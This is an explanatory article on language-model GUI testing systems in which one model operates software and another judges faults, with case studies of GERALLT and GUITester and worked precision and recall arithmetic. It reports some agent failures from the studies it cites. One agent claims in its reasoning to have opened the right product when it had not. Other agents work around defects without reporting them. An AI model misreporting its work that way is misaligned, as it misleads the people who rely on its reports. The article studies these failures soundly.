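# Agent pairs in which one language model operates software and a second watches for faults

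## The controller, the monitor and how a monitor's mistakes are counted

Software teams test a program's graphical user interface (GUI), which includes its windows, buttons and forms, by having people click through it and write down what goes wrong. A pair of language models can do part of this work. The controller operates the program, and the monitor looks for faults without performing any actions. *Automated Testing of the GUI of a Real-Life Engineering Software* (Rosenbach, Heidrich and Weinert, 2025) presents GERALLT, a system that uses such a pair to test engineering software. In one step, the controller clicks "Next" partway through a setup wizard. The monitor receives screenshots from before and after the click, along with a sentence about what the controller did. It answers "okay" or "problem", and gives a reason if it reports a problem.

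The same arrangement can check the controller instead of the program. For example, after an agent books a flight, the monitor can read the screenshots faster than a person can to check whether the agent booked the right one. How useful its verdict is depends on how many real faults it misses and how many false ones it reports.

### How a model operates a program

Older GUI automation ran on scripts, which someone had to update whenever the layout changed. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, a survey by Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), describes a more flexible approach in which the model takes a request in ordinary language, analyses the screen and picks the next action. The model needs no access to the program's internals, since most applications already have an interface made for people.

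The model receives the screen as a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. An accessibility tree is a structured description of the interface that operating systems and browsers generate for screen readers and similar aids. According to *OSWorld-Human* (2025), it lists each element's role, name, value and place in the hierarchy, and includes elements that the screenshot does not show. Some systems also mark every clickable element in the screenshot with a number. The benchmark *OS-Omni* (2026) supports both trees and screenshots, but its main protocol uses only screenshots.

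Agents choose each action from a fixed list: click, type, scroll, choose from a menu or tick a box. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a set of healthcare-administration tasks, agents that receive the tree pick an element by its identifier, while agents that work from screenshots must also infer where to act. Clicking just beside a button is therefore mostly a mistake made by agents that work from screenshots.

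The controller outputs text, such as "click(42)". Ordinary code parses the text, tries the action on the program and adds an entry to the action log. Each entry in GERALLT's log holds the action, the controller's explanation for it and a status that records only whether the action was carried out. The explanation may be wrong, and a click that was carried out may still have hit the wrong button.

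In symbols, let g be the task, oₜ the screen at step t, aₜ the action and Lₜ the log so far. One turn of the loop is then:

aₜ = C(g, oₜ, Lₜ): the controller C chooses an action.

oₜ₊₁: the program responds with its next screen.

vₜ = M(g, oₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁, ℓₜ): the monitor M computes a verdict, where ℓₜ is whatever part of the log it receives.

A run is the sequence τ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₙ), which papers often call a trajectory. A monitor that judges the run as a whole computes v = M(g, τ).

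*GUI Testing Arena* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats each action, together with the states before and after it, as one unit and checks that unit for a defect. The paper also points out that the screen shows only part of the program's state, so a monitor, however it is prompted, can find a defect only if some action brings the defect into view. For example, if a "Save" button displays "Saved" but writes nothing to disk, comparing screenshots will not reveal the fault until somebody reopens the file.

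### Four design choices

Monitors differ a good deal in their inputs. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three run-level monitors for web tasks. The evaluator from the WebVoyager benchmark reads screenshots and the controller's final answer but not the actions. WebJudge reads the actions and a few selected screenshots but not the final answer. The paper's own Universal Verifier reads the actions, the final answer and screenshots, which it selects separately for each criterion of success.

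*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose task was to open the product in the second row, second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this. Lù and colleagues warn that a judge without screenshots is open to this error. The controller's stated reasons can therefore mislead a monitor as well as help it understand a step.

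Another choice is when the monitor gives its verdict. Before an action, the monitor has no oₜ₊₁ to look at and must predict the effect, but only a verdict at this point can prevent a mistaken purchase. Just after the action, it can compare the screens from before and after. At the end of the run, it has everything, including the late consequences of an early mistake, but the run may be too long to check easily. Rosset and colleagues note that some runs take hundreds of steps and that a failure may appear in only one screenshot deep inside the run.

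The monitor's builders may give it a test basis, which is a written statement of how the particular program should behave, or they may leave it to rely on what the model has learned about software in general.

A monitor's verdict may go onto a list for developers, return to the controller as advice, block an action, or determine which runs become training data. The effect of a mistake depends on how the verdict is used. A developer can dismiss a false alarm after looking at the screenshots, but if the monitor can block actions, each false alarm stops the work. If a monitor misses faults while selecting training data, the next controller learns from failed runs labeled "success".

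### Software defects and controller errors

Suppose the controller clicks "Next" and nothing changes. The button may be broken, the click may have missed it, the program may be correctly refusing to continue because a required field is empty, or the next page may be slow to load. All four cases can produce the same pair of screenshots, but only the broken button is clearly a software defect, a fault in the program being operated. The missed click is a controller error. Deciding which of the four happened is called attribution, and a monitor usually needs more than oₜ and oₜ₊₁ to do it, such as the coordinates of the click, the status in the log, or a rule about which fields the form requires.

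Zhao and colleagues separate display defects, such as overlapping elements or wrong content, from interaction defects, such as an operation that gets no response or a link that leads to the wrong page. Display defects are easier to attribute because the controller's intended action rarely matters when, for example, two labels overlap. Interaction defects are harder to attribute because they are defined by what should have followed an action, so a controller's mistakes can look like nearly any of them.

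Studies that judge controllers classify failures differently. Rosset and colleagues call a failure uncontrollable if it comes from a login wall without credentials, a discontinued product or a fully booked restaurant, and controllable if the agent picked the wrong product, gave up after one attempt or claimed success without evidence. An uncontrollable failure need not involve a software defect, since a shop that correctly reports an item as sold out is working properly. The judge in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) labels each run as pass, failed or environment error, and the success rate excludes environment errors. This makes sense for scoring an agent, but the excluded runs may be the ones of interest to someone looking for software defects.

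### The oracle problem

Any verdict of "okay" or "problem" needs a standard of correct behaviour. In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of obtaining one. Barr, Harman and colleagues sort the known solutions by where the standard comes from in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal specification. A derived oracle uses some other artefact, such as an earlier version of the program. An implicit oracle detects behaviour that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. Where none of these is adequate, a person has to decide whether the behaviour is correct.

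Barr and colleagues define two properties of a test oracle that correspond to a monitor's two kinds of mistake. Let D(a) mean that the oracle accepts behaviour a, and G(a) that a is actually correct. The oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), which rules out missed faults. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), which rules out false alarms. They hold that test oracles cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

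Language models make it easy to get a verdict without establishing the basis for it. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in which a model writes the oracle or acts as one, and asked what a person could cite to defend the verdict. In 42 of the studies, the verdict needed no specification. In 17, it relied mainly on the model's own knowledge. Seven of those 17 dealt with interactive or visual systems such as mobile apps, GUIs and self-driving cars, plausibly because no executable specification was available. A monitor that passes the "Next" click because setup wizards usually behave that way also relies on its own knowledge. It may well be right, but if a developer replies that the program is meant to work differently, there is no other evidence to support the monitor's verdict.

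A standard taken from the program itself has a different weakness, because it can include the program's faults. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews evidence that model-written tests tend to capture what code does rather than what its developers intended. In one experiment it cites, generating tests from faulty code cut fault detection from 25% to about 14%. A monitor that learned what is normal from earlier screens would presumably have the same problem and accept a defect that appears every time.

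*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the same request to an agent can have several acceptable results, so the standard for judging the agent must allow for variation and still catch real failures. For example, two controllers may make the same booking through different pages, and a monitor that checks for only one route will report the other as a fault.

### Counting the mistakes

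A false alarm is a report of a fault where there is none. A missed fault is one that occurred in what the monitor saw and that it did not report. Four quantities follow:

precision = real faults reported / all faults reported

recall = real faults reported / all real faults

false-alarm rate = false alarms / all sound steps

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either one is low.

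In an invented example, a controller takes 1,000 steps, 20 of which contain a fault. The monitor catches 80% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound steps.

| | Monitor reports a fault | Monitor reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound steps | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

If a monitor catches 80% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, then in 1,000 steps with 20 faults it reports 16 real faults and 49 false ones. Its precision is 16/65, or about 25%, and its F1 is 0.38. Precision is low because the base rate, the share of steps that are faulty, is only 2%. If 500 of the 1,000 steps were faulty, the same monitor would report 400 real faults and 25 false ones, with a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86. To reach 80% precision on the original 20 faults, it would have to cut its false alarms from 49 to 4, or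 about 0.4% of sound steps.

This matters for reading benchmarks, because many of them contain far more faults than ordinary use does. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into runs on a simulated customer-support desk (with no GUI) so that 300 of 400 runs were faulty. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply reported 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. If faults made up 5% of traffic, its precision would be 0.09. A smaller model reported 99% of the faulty runs and all the clean ones, which makes it useless, but its F1 on this set works out to 0.85. Precision can also be very low on GUI data. When Lù and colleagues had GPT-4o mini look for unwanted side effects in web runs, using the accessibility tree, it found 71% of the cases experts had marked, but only 7% of its reports were right.

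Recall can also overstate how good a monitor is. Four of Mohammadi's six fault types left the final reply unchanged, so the judge that saw only the reply could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the fault type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs exactly as often. A recall figure should therefore come with a false-alarm rate, preferably measured on fault-free cases that resemble the faulty ones.

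Many studies report agreement with human labels instead. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the amount that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the monitor and human agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each assigned verdicts at random while keeping their own proportions of "fault" and "no fault". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. In the invented example, the monitor agrees with the truth on 94.7% of steps, pₑ is 0.918, and kappa is about 0.36. A monitor that always answered "okay" would agree with the truth on 98% of steps but have a kappa of 0. If the monitor and human both use a single label, the same one, for every case, pₑ is 1 and kappa is undefined.

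A tester counts a fault as the positive result, but studies of run-level judges usually count success as positive. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) states this explicitly, and Rosset and colleagues use "false positive" for a failed run that the verifier credits with success. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, the "false positives" are criteria that the judge passed too leniently. In these studies, a false positive is therefore a missed fault and a false negative is a false alarm.

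The switch changes the scores too. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) compares an automatic judge with human reviewers on 100 runs. They agreed that 23 runs succeeded and 71 failed, and the judge rejected the other 6, which the humans had passed.

| Measure | Success counted as positive | Fault counted as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 23/23 = 100% | 71/77 = 92% |
| Recall | 23/29 = 79% | 71/71 = 100% |
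| F1 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The judge missed no faults and raised six false alarms, but a reader who took the 79% for recall of faults would conclude that it had missed about a fifth of them. Kappa is the same under both conventions because it treats the two labels alike. The results below use "false alarm" and "missed fault", whatever the original study called them, because these terms also mean the same thing under both conventions.

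## GERALLT: a two-agent test of engineering software

GERALLT, the system behind the "Next" button example, tests a program called RCE at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Rosenbach and colleagues presented it at a software-testing workshop in April 2025. The design is close to the simplest possible controller and monitor, and the paper includes both prompts, so readers can check what information each model had. There is less evidence on how well the system works. The researchers ran the pair on one part of RCE, sorted its reports by hand and discussed the ones they judged correct with RCE's developers.

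### Why RCE's developers test by hand

Engineers use RCE (Remote Component Environment) to link simulations into a chain, for example to model an aircraft or a satellite. They add each of their own simulations through the six-page tool integration wizard, where they enter the kind of tool, its name, its inputs and outputs, its properties, its launch settings and the command that runs it. In *Developing an Interface between an LLM and the GUI of RCE*, the bachelor's thesis that led to GERALLT, Rosenbach (2024) calls adding a tool one of the hardest tasks for new users.

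*Automated and Manual Testing in the Development of the Research Software RCE* (Mischke, Schaffert and colleagues, 2022) describes how RCE's developers, who have little time for testing, divide it between automated and manual tests. The automated tests mostly guard against changes that break something that used to work. They help less with the interface. Mischke and colleagues argue that the more directly users deal with a feature, the more its correct behaviour includes being simple and intuitive, which is hard to define in an automated test. In their experience, automated GUI tests also need infrastructure that costs more than the bugs it finds are worth. These tests also do not make up for developers' "blind spots", such as how two features interact or whether the interface is consistent overall.

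So before each release the whole team tests by hand, on up to ten combinations of operating system, desktop and Java version. The test cases are in plain English, and testers should also try things the cases leave out. The testers are the developers, who also have to fix bugs during the same weeks. Rosenbach and colleagues say a typical session takes five to seven engineers one to three weeks. That is between 5 and 21 person-weeks if they test full time.

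### One iteration

Rosenbach and colleagues ask the controller to act as a GUI tester, cover every page of the wizard and use as many different interface elements as possible, but they give it no steps to follow.

At the start of each iteration, a parser reads the wizard's widgets from Windows and writes them as a tree in JSON, a structured text format. Every widget has a name, a type, an ID number and a position, and some have a state, such as whether a box is ticked. In the thesis, Rosenbach found around 70,000 elements in RCE's interface. To get the tree down to a usable size, he removed duplicates and everything invisible or disabled, which left just over a hundred elements for the whole program and 21 for the wizard's first page.

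Ordinary code then assembles the controller's prompt. It contains, in order, a role ("an automated system that controls the software RCE"), the task, relevant parts of RCE's documentation, the widget tree, the permitted actions for each type of widget, the action log and a request for the next action. GPT-4o, the model used for both agents, also receives a screenshot. The researchers left out any explanation of what RCE is for because they wanted the controller to behave like a new user. They added the documentation after early trials in which the controller got stuck, mainly because the wizard rejected what it typed, such as a badly formed path.

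The controller answers with an action, such as "click(134478)", and an explanation, such as "click next to get to the second page". The code attempts the action on the widget with that ID and logs the result. The example settings on *gerallt*, an ecosyste.ms index page for the project's public code, cap the log at 20 actions.

The second agent is the monitor, which the paper calls the evaluator. It is prompted to act as "a very experienced GUI Tester" and look for inconsistencies, unexpected behaviour and elements that are not visible. The prompt also lists things that human testers typically catch: the size and position of elements, the content and frequency of messages, the alignment of radio buttons and drop-down menus, the section titles, and whether the colours match the theme. The monitor also receives the before-and-after screenshots and the sentence about the action, and must give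 its verdict in JSON.

| | Controller | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| View of the screen | Widget tree and current screenshot | Screenshots before and after the action |
| Actions it learns about | Earlier actions in the log | Only the latest |
| Details of an action | Command, explanation, whether it succeeded | Explanation |
| Guidance on RCE | Relevant documentation | None, only a general checklist |

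The verdict goes to the human user. The controller's prompt does not include it, so the controller never retries a suspicious step.

### Gaps in the monitor's information

The monitor's only description of the action is the controller's own explanation, which the code copies into the prompt. The controller writes this explanation before acting, but the monitor's prompt presents it as the action performed between the two images. If the controller explains that it will click "Next" but outputs the ID of the "Cancel" button, the wizard closes and the monitor has good reason to report a serious software defect. The monitor could have recognised a controller error if it had also been given the command and the widget tree.

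Failed actions cause the same kind of problem. GERALLT calls the monitor after every attempted action. If the controller tries to click a disabled button, the log records the failure, but the monitor receives only a sentence about a click and two identical screenshots, so the button looks unresponsive.

Such failures may have been common. In the thesis, GPT-4o tried ten times to integrate a small Python script using the same wizard. On average, it completed 23.2 of the 31 required actions. It took 56.4 actions in an average run, of which 13 could not be carried out, 4.2 were wrong and 6.9 had no effect, or 43% in total. That earlier controller had no screenshots, so GERALLT's may well do better, but Rosenbach and colleagues do not report its error rate.

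The thesis also reports that the controller could overwrite the wizard's error message, which no user can edit, because it acts through a programming library instead of a mouse and keyboard. Rosenbach blocked writing to that field. A monitor watching such an overwrite could describe the screen accurately and still report something that could never happen to a user.

The monitor sees only the latest action, so it can catch only faults that show within one step. The command on the wizard's last page can refer to inputs the user defined on the third. If the wizard lost one of those inputs, the monitor could not detect it, because it has no record of what the controller entered earlier. Such a fault involves an interaction between features, one of the blind spots that manual testing at DLR is meant to cover. With the short prompt, each verdict takes little compute and an early misjudgement cannot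 influence later ones, but a monitor with no memory can also report the same false fault on page after page.

Without the documentation, the monitor could both report false faults and miss real ones. According to the excerpt in the controller's prompt, the path to a mapping file must be relative to the tool directory. If the controller enters an absolute path and the wizard correctly rejects it, the monitor may report a fault because the path looks reasonable. If the wizard wrongly accepted the path, the monitor would presumably answer "okay". The early trials had already shown that a model without documentation lacks the information to tell what the wizard will accept. However, a monitor that has read why a message appears may stop noticing that the message would confuse a newcomer, and GERALLT was built partly to find unintuitive behaviour. The researchers did not compare monitors with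 and without the documentation.

The checklist also doesn't describe how RCE should behave. It lists colours and titles as things to check without giving the right ones. Mughal and Bilal count an inspectable description of a program's intended behaviour as a specification, but not an instruction to judge. By that definition, GERALLT's monitor has no specification and has to rely mostly on its training to judge what is correct. Because the checklist is mostly about appearance, it may have led the monitor to focus on alignment rather than whether the wizard worked, although the prompt also covers unexpected behaviour in general.

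### Nine runs

The researchers started nine fresh copies of GERALLT with the same prompt. GPT-4o's answers vary from run to run, and the researchers considered this useful because the runs then cover more of the program. The controllers performed 752 actions in total, about 84 per run, and the monitors reported a problem after 72 of them.

Rosenbach and colleagues sorted these 72 reports by hand, counting a report as correct if it accurately described the state of the interface. Seven were correct. Two pairs of these each shared a cause, so the seven reports covered five distinct issues, ranging from visual problems to functional errors.

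The precision is therefore 7/72, or 9.7%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 5% to 19%. This interval is somewhat too narrow because the formula treats the 72 reports as independent. They come from nine similar trips through the same six pages, and a single quirk of the model could account for many of them.

Given how the researchers sorted the reports, most of the 65 false alarms were presumably misreadings of the screen, such as a complaint that fully visible text was cut off, rather than accurate remarks that the developers considered too trivial to fix. The paper gives no examples of false alarms and does not break them down by cause. Anyone improving the design would need to know how many followed a failed action, how many came from ignorance of RCE's rules and how many were errors of vision.

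Recall is unknown. Rosenbach and colleagues had no list of known defects to compare against, as they acknowledge, and they report no check of the 680 actions that the monitor passed. The number of faults among those 680 makes an enormous difference to recall and hardly any to the false-alarm rate:

| Faulty steps among the 680 passed | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8.7% |
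| 7 (1%) | 50% | 8.8% |
| 34 (5%) | 17% | 9.1% |
| 68 (10%) | 9% | 9.6% |

These figures assume that the 65 wrongly described steps contained no other fault. If so, the monitor raised a false alarm on roughly one in eleven sound steps, regardless of how many faults it missed.

A small spot check would not have been enough to estimate recall precisely. If the researchers had inspected 100 of the 680 steps at random and found no faults, up to about 3% of the rest could still have been faulty. That would be about 20 steps, so recall could be as low as 26%. They would have had to inspect most of the 680 steps, which is tedious but feasible for a data set of this size.

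### The "invalid path" message

The paper describes one of the five issues in detail. The controller opens a pop-up window for launch settings, which has fields for the tool's directory, its version, a working directory and the maximum number of copies that may run at once. It fills in the first field. RCE checks the fields from top to bottom and shows one message at a time, so it then shows a message that the version must not be empty.

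The controller types "1.0" into the version field. RCE accepts this, moves to the next empty field and displays "Invalid path to working directory". The monitor outputs "problem", with the explanation that the message is inconsistent because it is "visible even though no path was provided".

The criticism is fair. Someone who has just typed a version number sees a message that a path they never entered is invalid, when the program could have reported that the field is empty. RCE should require a path, so a test that checked only whether the program blocks an incomplete form would pass. The problem is also noticeable without documentation, because the wording itself is odd.

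Rosenbach and colleagues also credit the monitor with observing that RCE properly explains the empty version field but not the empty working directory. The screenshots show this contrast, but the monitor's printed reason doesn't mention the version message, so the comparison may be the researchers' own. People can easily read more into a model's short remarks than it wrote, and a stricter reader might have sorted some of the 72 reports differently.

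This example also suggests that the monitor missed some faults. The message should appear whenever someone fills in the pop-up from top to bottom. In the thesis, GPT-4o added the launch settings in every run, and GERALLT's controller had instructions to cover all the pages, so it probably triggered the message in several of the nine runs. Yet the seven correct reports covered five issues, two of them reported twice and the other three once. If the message did appear in most runs, the monitor missed it more often than it reported it. This is a guess, because the paper does not list which pages each run reached or the order in which the controller filled the fields, but it suggests low recall on individual steps.

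Repeated runs can make up for some of that. Three of the five issues were each reported only once in nine runs, which suggests that the pair could have found more with further runs. Each further run would also have produced about seven false alarms.

### What the developers' agreement is worth

The development team agreed with the monitor on all five issues, and agreed that these were blind spots they had not consciously noticed during manual testing. This is the best evidence in the paper, because developers and users had already tested the wizard extensively. A benchmark with planted defects can't show that a monitor finds problems a program's own developers have overlooked.

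It still has weaknesses. The developers discussed only the five issues that the researchers had kept, so their agreement doesn't show whether the 65 rejections were correct. Five out of five is also a small sample, compatible with a long-run agreement rate of only about 50%. The developers and researchers were not entirely independent, since Alexander Weinert, one of GERALLT's three authors, also co-wrote the 2022 paper on how the RCE team tests its software. The "blind spot" claim relies on the developers' memory, and the GERALLT paper reports no search of the team's bug tracker for earlier complaints about the same issues.

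Whether the developers fixed the issues would be a harder test than whether they agreed, because a fix takes them time. The paper does not report any fixes, but *RippleGUItester* (Su, Pradel and Chen, 2026) does. Its system runs the same clicks on a program before and after a code change, and GPT-5.2 judges whether any difference on screen is a bug. The researchers reported 26 bugs to the developers of Firefox and three other desktop programs. The developers fixed 16, confirmed 2, were still discussing 6 and said the remaining 2 were intended behaviour. Those two had passed the researchers' own inspection, so even careful outsiders sometimes mistake a design decision for a fault.

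### Five issues against 65 false alarms

A developer who uses GERALLT has to read about ten reports for each correct one, and 14 for each distinct issue. If each report takes five minutes, sorting all 72 takes six hours, or 72 minutes per distinct issue. A run of the earlier controller cost about $2 according to the thesis, so nine longer runs with a second model probably cost some tens of dollars, which is cheap compared with the developer's time.

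For a team that spends at least five person-weeks on a manual session, six hours seems reasonable for five issues it had overlooked, provided they are worth fixing. The only one described in full is a badly worded message. The value also depends on who sorts the reports. Here, researchers with an interest in the outcome did the sorting, and they presumably read every report with care. A busy developer who finds that nine out of ten reports are bad may start skimming and dismiss the valid one. GERALLT would be useless as an automatic gate that holds up a release whenever it reports a problem, since it would have stopped the work about eight times per run, nearly always for no reason.

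The comparison with manual testing is limited. A manual session covers all of RCE on several systems, while GERALLT covered one wizard on Windows. It could click and enter text but could not drag and drop, which other parts of RCE require, and its builders excluded accessibility and security from the test. No human tester worked through the wizard under the same conditions, so nobody knows how many issues a person would have found in six hours. The researchers also did not test the monitor with inputs added or removed, so it is impossible to tell which design choice reduced precision the most.

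RippleGUItester gives some idea of how much room for improvement there is. Of its 319 reports on 111 code changes, 148 were correct, a precision of 46%. Su and colleagues give their monitor several things that GERALLT's lacks: the same screen from the older version of the program, a description of the code change's purpose, and instructions to ignore differences caused by failed or delayed steps. A further filter removes duplicates and reports that arose because a screen had not finished loading. RippleGUItester also uses a much newer model than GPT-4o. Any of these could explain why its precision is higher than GERALLT's, though still below 50%, and the programs and the kinds of bugs differ as well.

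Rosenbach's thesis had ended with a different plan, in which the controller would carry out existing GUI test cases and a vision model would decide from the screenshots whether each one had passed. RCE's team already had manual test cases in plain English, which would have given the monitor at least a partial standard. GERALLT's open-ended search can find problems that nobody thought to write a test for, such as the "invalid path" message, but its monitor has no test cases to judge against.

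In the paper, Rosenbach and colleagues say their main aim for future work is a comparison with manual testing. They do not appear to have since published that comparison or a rerun with a newer model. The public code has two commits and no releases, according to ecosyste.ms.

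## GUITester: noticing an anomaly and explaining it as separate jobs

GERALLT's monitor had to decide in a single answer whether a screen looked wrong and whether RCE had caused the problem, and it had no record of where the controller had clicked. GUITester, a system for testing Android apps, gives these two decisions to different models and marks the clicks on the screenshots. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) also ran it on defects they knew about in advance, so they can report recall.

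### Two ways to lose a defect

The paper opens with a to-do app whose "Clear Completed" command should remove finished tasks but leaves them in the list. UI-TARS-72B, a model trained to operate interfaces, noticed that the finished tasks were still visible. It guessed that the command might need a confirmation and looked for another way to reach its goal. Gao and colleagues call this goal-oriented masking. An agent trained to complete tasks treats a defect as an obstacle to work around and does not report it.

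GUI-Owl-32B, another model of this type, concluded that it had probably picked the wrong element or clicked in the wrong place. The paper calls this execution-bias attribution, meaning that the agent mistakes a software defect for an error caused by its own imprecision.

GUITester correctly reported a defect, but its explanation described a click on a checkbox instead of the "Clear Completed" command. Ticking a checkbox would not normally remove a task, so a developer who followed the report literally might find nothing wrong.

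The paper shows a few such failures but doesn't count how often each kind occurs. Better evidence for self-blame comes from outside software testing. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6-Sol on 24 puzzle boards that earlier moves had made unsolvable, where the game rejects further moves without any message. In two-thirds of the runs, the model put the rejections down to missed clicks and tried other targets. It recovered in only 8 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the board required recovery, the model blamed missed clicks in only 3 runs and recovered in 23. The game had no defect, but the model faced the same choice between blaming its click and blaming the state of the program. The researchers already knew that the boards required recovery when they added the sentence, whereas a monitor would have to work that out.

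The evidence is weaker for the idea that agents overlook defects because they are pursuing some other goal. In *SWEeper-Bench*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) told agents to find and fix problems in web applications, and the agents still passed over visible faults. In Focalboard, a project-board program, a shared board fails to appear in the recipient's sidebar. All four agents the researchers inspected reached the empty sidebar. Two fixed the bug, GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment, and Claude Opus 5 judged the behaviour intended because it matched the program's existing tests. An agent looking for bugs still needs a reason to think a particular screen is wrong.

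### Planner, Executor, Monitor and Reflector

GUITester runs four agents in a loop. The Planner writes a list of subtasks, and the Executor, which is the controller, works through them. The Monitor and the Reflector divide the job that one monitor does in GERALLT.

The Planner, which runs on Qwen3-VL-Plus, breaks a task into subtasks. Some lead towards the goal. Others, called test intents, have the Executor try another route to the same function, enter awkward input or check that a control does what it should. If the task involves searching for "Contact supplier", for example, the Planner may add a subtask that enters an empty string and then "@@@@@@###$", which an agent taking the shortest path would never try.

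The Executor is an existing GUI model, either UI-TARS or GUI-Owl. It receives the subtask, the current screen and its earlier actions in that subtask, and outputs one action.

After each action the Monitor, which runs on GPT-4o, computes

cₜ = Monitor(s, oₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁),

where s is the subtask and cₜ is DONE, CONTINUE or FAIL. It decides only whether something unexpected happened, and leaves the cause open. The paper's pseudocode gives the Monitor all the subtask's steps so far instead of just the latest one, so it isn't clear how much history it has.

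The Reflector, which also uses Qwen3-VL-Plus, runs only after a FAIL. It reads the screens and actions of the current subtask, with each click position marked on the screenshot. It then attributes the FAIL to either a software defect (no response, wrong navigation or an unexpected result) or a controller error (the wrong type of action or the wrong inputs).

| Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|
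| DONE | The code clears the subtask's steps and starts the next subtask |
| CONTINUE | The Executor chooses another action |
| FAIL | The Reflector judges the cause before the Executor can act again |
| FAIL, then controller error | The Executor retries, up to a step limit |
| FAIL, then software defect | GUITester reports the defect and the Planner makes a new plan |

In the paper's example, the Executor clicks "Bookmarked Playlists" in the video app NewPipe and arrives at a screen labelled "Subscriptions". An agent working alone might go back and look for the playlists elsewhere. In GUITester, the Monitor returns FAIL, and the code does not call the Executor again until the Reflector has reached a verdict. The Reflector first reports a navigation defect, then suggests going back to try another route.

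This works only if the Monitor returns FAIL. After a CONTINUE, the Executor can work around the defect just as a single agent could. The Reflector can overrule the Monitor's false alarms, but it can recover a missed fault only if the Monitor returns FAIL on a later step in the same subtask. If the subtask ends in DONE, the code clears its steps and the Reflector never reads them. The Reflector can also miss a fault itself by attributing a real defect to the controller.

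GUITester finds a known defect only if the Executor triggers it, the Monitor notices it and the Reflector attributes it to the program. If each stage succeeded two-thirds of the time, the system would find about 30% of defects, close to its best single-attempt recall of 28%. Gao and colleagues report only the end result, so readers can't tell which stage loses the most defects.

### GUITestBench

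The benchmark, GUITestBench, contains 26 real defects that the researchers collected from public GitHub issues for 12 Android apps. They took the three fault modes (no response, unexpected result and wrong navigation) from Zhao and colleagues, and they also separate functional defects from user-experience defects. A functional defect belongs to one component, such as a "Backup and Restore" entry that opens "Network Settings". A user-experience defect lies in how several components work together. In one example, a user creates a file, writes in it and saves it. Each step appears to work, but the directory is empty afterwards.

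A language model turned the 26 defects into 143 tasks, none of which mentions a defect. Defect-oriented tasks spell out the actions that trigger the defect. Exploration-oriented tasks give only a goal, and working toward it triggers the defect. One such goal is creating a waypoint for Liverpool in an app that drops the minus sign from the longitude. In 89 of the tasks, a single action on the right screen triggers the defect, and the other 54 need a sequence of actions.

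The 143 tasks average about five and a half per defect, so the results rest on far fewer than 143 independent cases. The researchers also ran each candidate exploration task with a GUI agent and kept only those in which the agent reached the defect, so an agent freely exploring an unfamiliar app would probably encounter defects less often.

For single-action defects, the scoring code checks whether the agent was on the right screen and performed the triggering action. For multi-action defects, Claude 4 Sonnet reads the run along with a description and screenshots of the defect, and decides whether the agent reproduced it. The paper describes no check that the agent's report names the right fault, and the prompt for the single agents asks them to report only the text "GUI_BUG". *GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a later and larger benchmark, compared this scorer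 with human labels and found that it recognised 73% of the correct detections, so GUITestBench may also undercount successes.

Recall is the share of the 143 tasks in which the agent found the target defect. Precision is the number of tasks in which it found the target defect divided by the number in which it reported any defect. A task with one correct report and four false ones therefore counts the same as a task with only one correct report. But a report of a real defect that isn't on the list counts as false.

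### More reports at about the same precision

Gao and colleagues compared GUITester with six GUI models working alone and with Mobile-Agent-V3, an existing multi-agent system built for navigation. Each ran the tasks three times. The best single agent was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was also the best Executor for GUITester. The paper gives recall and F1 but not precision, which follows from

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1).

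For GUITester over three attempts, precision is 0.489 × 0.479 / (0.958 − 0.489), or 50%. Dividing the number of detected tasks by precision gives the number of tasks with a report.

| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Recall | F1 | Implied precision | Implied tasks with a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, one attempt | 16.73% | 22.95% | 37% | 66 of 143 |
| In GUITester, one attempt | 28.10% | 32.18% | 38% | 107 of 143 |
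| Alone, three attempts | 26.95% | 33.35% | 44% | 88 of 143 |
| In GUITester, three attempts | 47.90% | 48.90% | 50% | 137 of 143 |

The single-attempt figures are averages over three runs, so the implied values are approximate. In one attempt, GUITester finds about 40 defects where the single agent finds 24, because it reports a defect in many more tasks and is right about equally often. That is a real improvement, since indiscriminate extra reports would normally lower precision. But in about six in ten tasks where GUITester reports a defect, none of its reports are correct, even though a separate model has checked each anomaly for controller error.

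The three-attempt result is harder to interpret. GUITester reported something in nearly every task, so its reports hardly distinguish one task from another. If the scorer credits any report from a run that triggered the defect, a system that always reported a defect would have a recall equal to the rate at which its controller triggered defects. Gao and colleagues don't give that rate, so readers can't tell how much of the 47.9% reflects judgement.

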